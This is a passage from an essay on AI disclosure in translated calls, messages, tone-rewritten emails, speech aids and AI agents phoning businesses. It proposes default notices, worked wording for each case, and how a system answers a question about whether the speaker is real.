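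If the system doesn't disclose that it is translating, the tenant avoids prejudice against foreigners for the length of the call, which is useful when someone rings to ask whether a flat is still available. But the tenant also risks being blamed for a mistranslation such as "I won't pay", and can't weigh that risk properly without knowing how well the system translates.

The notice protects the listener, and it also protects the speaker from the software's mistakes, so neither should be able to switch it off alone. Two people who talk every week can agree to skip it. In OpenAI's terms, the notice should be a default that only an explicit choice can override, so that a system doesn't drop it merely because the conversation sounds friendly. An operator could add or remove signals but would have to keep at least one.

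Relying on an opening notice is riskier when the AI clones the tenant's voice. A landlord who forgets the notice will seem to hear the tenant speaking directly, and may later trust anyone with the same voice. A caption, or the original speech playing underneath, keeps reminding the landlord and lets the tenant keep the cloned voice. A robotic effect is a poor default here because it would remove most of what the tenant gains from the clone.

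Voice cloning also needs a separate switch. Speakers should decide whether their own voices are copied, so the default should be a generic voice until the speaker asks for something else. Microsoft's default in Teams is the reverse. A listener who finds the clone confusing should be able to replace it with a generic voice in their own headphones, since nobody else would hear the difference.

When rent is at stake, the graded rule treats the two calls alike and adds the original speech to both. For a grandmother chatting with her grandson through a clone of his voice, it would give only one notice, since she already knows he doesn't speak Portuguese.

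### Messages and emails

A label on a translated text message takes no time to hear and interrupts nobody, so it makes little difference whether the system labels every message or gives one notice at the start of the thread, until somebody forwards a message. If the landlord forwards the tenant's "I can't pay before the tenth" to a letting agent, the agent won't see the notice. Each message should therefore include its own label, preferably with the original Portuguese below.

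The tenant loses some privacy, as on a call, and may get fewer replies from prejudiced people. A tenant who reads English well enough to check the message could reasonably remove the label, but others shouldn't be able to, for the same reason as on calls. An employer that answers customers through the same software could keep the label on even when its staff would rather remove it.

Sometimes the software belongs to the reader. If the landlord's own phone translates a Portuguese message at the landlord's request, the tenant needn't label anything and may never know. The phone should still keep the translation visibly separate from the original, especially if it translates automatically. Otherwise, the landlord may quote the English back as the tenant's words.

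An email reworded for tone is different because the sender can normally read the result. Suppose a tenant who is fluent in English asks for a politer version of "I'm sick of asking about the boiler", reads it and sends it. The landlord may think the tenant is more patient than they are, but people have always given that impression by waiting until the next morning to write. This hardly justifies a label that could make the tenant seem less sincere or less competent. Silence and the graded rule both correctly leave the email unlabelled.

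The defaults get this case right only if the tenant can review the softened message before approving it, which a button that softens and sends in one step doesn't allow. Before sending, the system should also point out any new commitment in plain terms, for example "In this version, you promise to pay on the tenth". The sender should decide whether to add a label, unless an employer, a university or a court has its own rule, and the landlord can always ask whether AI rephrased the message.

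### The speech aid

A notice about a speech aid can reveal a disability and doesn't help the landlord, so both the opening notice and the constant signal do harm as compulsory defaults. Only the user should be able to turn a signal on, not an employer or a phone company.

If the device expands two selected words into a paragraph and speaks it before the user has read it, that paragraph falls in the bottom row of the graded rule's scale. The device should show the user the paragraph first, even though that is slower. Telling the landlord that a machine made up part of it would penalize the user for the designer's choice.

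People who use speech aids may soon have a new reason to say so on the phone. Owen (2026), in *What Muse's paid-only AI phone calls mean for you*, relays a TechCrunch report that many businesses hang up on AI callers. A busy receptionist could easily mistake a synthetic voice that answers after a long pause for an AI caller. A saved phrase such as "I'm a person, and I type what I say" might keep the receptionist on the line. The phrase gives away some privacy, so the user should decide whether to use it.

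### The agent that phones a business

When an AI agent makes a call to run an errand for a user, the agent decides what to say, and the user may never say any of the words. In Goffman's terms, the agent is both animator and author, and the user is only the principal. Ordinary translation therefore gives the agent no reason to say "I" as if it were the user.

In September 2026 two personal agents, Instinct and Meta's Muse, began placing calls. The journalist Ivan Mehta tried ringing a friend through one of them and found that it didn't disclose enough for the friend to know why an agent was calling (*#38*, 2026). This is one person's trial of one assistant, but it illustrates why the person called needs to know whom the agent is calling for and why, as well as that it is an AI.

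These calls are becoming common. TechSpot's *Google's Gemini can now call businesses for you* reported in September that owners of Google's Pixel 11 phone could test the feature. *Meta brings Pixel-like Call for Me features to Muse for $20/month* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that Muse's calls to American businesses, in limited testing since September, opened to all paying US subscribers in November. Grok Bot, a rival agent, can also call individuals who have consented. Such advance consent can partly replace a notice, as long as the person knew what they were agreeing to.

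Disclosure can make the user's call fail, because businesses that hang up on AI callers will hang up sooner on one that introduces itself as an AI. Teng Ren, whose company makes the calling service CALL-E, gives a different reason for hang-ups in a company press release, *CALL-E Lets AI Agents in ChatGPT, Muse and OpenClaw Make Real Phone* (LiveNews.co.nz, 2026). He describes a restaurant host who murmurs "mm-hmm" to agree. The agent stops as though she had asked a question, then talks over her while she is checking the diary, so she realises it is an AI and hangs up.

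Ren's answer is software that handles pauses and interruptions as a person would. This should make the calls less irritating, but it also removes the clues the host used to work out what she was talking to, so she depends more on being told as the agent's timing improves.

*Hai AI phone call assistant* (Foroudian, 2026) describes a service that does tell her. Hai Call, which is still in testing, says that it is an AI and the user's assistant, and never pretends to be the user. This is the closest any of these products comes to an interpreter's introduction. Hai Call can also speak the business's language, so a tenant who speaks no English could have it ring a plumber.

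Hai Call and CALL-E both ask the user to approve a plan before they dial, but that approval doesn't cover every sentence the agent says. If the user wants a table at seven and the restaurant has one only at nine with a deposit, the agent needs instructions on whether it may accept. Grok Bot can negotiate bills, and *Grok Bot Can Now Make Phone Calls for You* (Hembree, 2026) warns users that they remain the caller of record. The person who answers also needs to know the limits of the agent's authority, or they may take a provisional answer as binding.

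When an AI agent makes a phone call for a user, silence is the wrong default because the listener would think a person was calling. An opening notice is mostly enough, provided the agent repeats it when someone transfers the call. The agent can then use "I" for itself and the user's name for the user. A constant signal adds less than it would on a translated call, because nearly every sentence ("She'd like a table for four") already makes it clear that the user isn't speaking. The most useful safeguard comes from the graded rule, under which the agent checks with the user before agreeing to anything outside the plan.

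Nobody on the calling side should be able to switch off the statement that the caller is an AI. The user can keep other details private, such as their symptoms when the agent books a clinic appointment, or their disability when it calls on a disabled person's behalf. Loosemore (2026), in *AI Agents Hit The Phones*, asks who could say that letting an agent ring a service isn't a "reasonable adjustment", the term in British equality law for changes that organisations must make for disabled people. He also worries that people with no such need will exploit the argument. A business that hangs up on every AI caller may turn away someone who can't use the phone any other way.

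Agents can also delegate tasks to other agents. Muse can hand an errand to CALL-E, and each company might assume that the other will explain the call. According to Mowshowitz, the revised *Model Spec* has a new note that a model shouldn't evade restrictions by delegating. A duty to give notice should likewise pass to whichever program speaks.

### Wording the notices

A notice has to be short enough for people to listen to it, and specific enough to correct the right belief. It should come in the system's own voice, never in the clone. These would suit the six cases:

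| Case | Notice |
|---|---|
| Translated call, generic voice | "The caller is speaking Portuguese. An AI system is translating, and you'll hear the system's voice. Please check dates and amounts." |
| Translated call, cloned voice | "The caller is speaking Portuguese. An AI system is translating, in a copy of the caller's voice. Please check dates and amounts." |
| Translated text message | "Translated from Portuguese by AI. Original below." |
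| Email reworded for tone | None if the sender approved it. Otherwise, "Reworded by AI. The sender has not checked this version." |
| Speech aid | None, unless the user chooses one, such as "I type what I say, so please give me a moment." |
| Agent phoning a restaurant | "Hello, I'm an AI assistant calling for Ana Silva about her table on Friday. I can change the time, but I'd have to ask her about any charge." |

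The notice for the cloned voice takes about nine seconds to say. Its last sentence gives the landlord something to do, unlike a warning such as "may contain errors". The tenant needs a notice too, because the landlord's replies come back through the same software. In Brazilian Portuguese, it could be "Um sistema de IA está traduzindo esta ligação. Confirme datas e valores" ("An AI system is translating this call. Confirm dates and amounts").

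None of these notices says that the translation is accurate. The system can't verify that, and a landlord who heard such an assurance would have less reason to question "I won't pay".

### "Is this really her speaking?"

Suppose the system is cloning the tenant's voice, and the landlord interrupts to ask, "Is this really her speaking?" A system that translates everything it hears will put the question to the tenant in Portuguese. She'll answer "Sim, sou eu", and the landlord will hear "Yes, it's me" in a clone of her voice. She answered truthfully and the system translated her correctly, but the landlord may have been asking about the voice, in which case the answer is false.

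The system should therefore first answer as itself: "This is the translation system. The caller is speaking Portuguese, and you're hearing an AI translation in a copy of her voice. The system can't confirm who she is. It will now ask her." Then it should translate the question and her reply. It should also tell her in Portuguese what it told the landlord, so that she isn't left out of the exchange.

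The sentence about identity matters because the system copies any voice it receives, so a fraudster playing recordings of the tenant would get the same clone. If money depends on the answer, the landlord should ring the tenant back on a number they already have.

With a generic voice, the answer is nearly the same, except that the voice is the system's. An agent calling without the user should say "No, I'm an AI assistant calling for her", and offer to have the user call back. A speech aid shouldn't answer at all, because the question is for its user, who may say "Yes, it's me" and nothing more.

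Under any of the four defaults, neither the speaker nor the operator should be able to make a translation system or an agent answer this question falsely. This is stricter than OpenAI's 2025 rule on lying, which explicit instructions can override, but consistent with the usage policies' ban on denying being an AI. If the tenant has told the software not to mention the translation, it should warn her before dialling that it will still answer truthfully if the landlord asks, so that she can decide whether to make the call.
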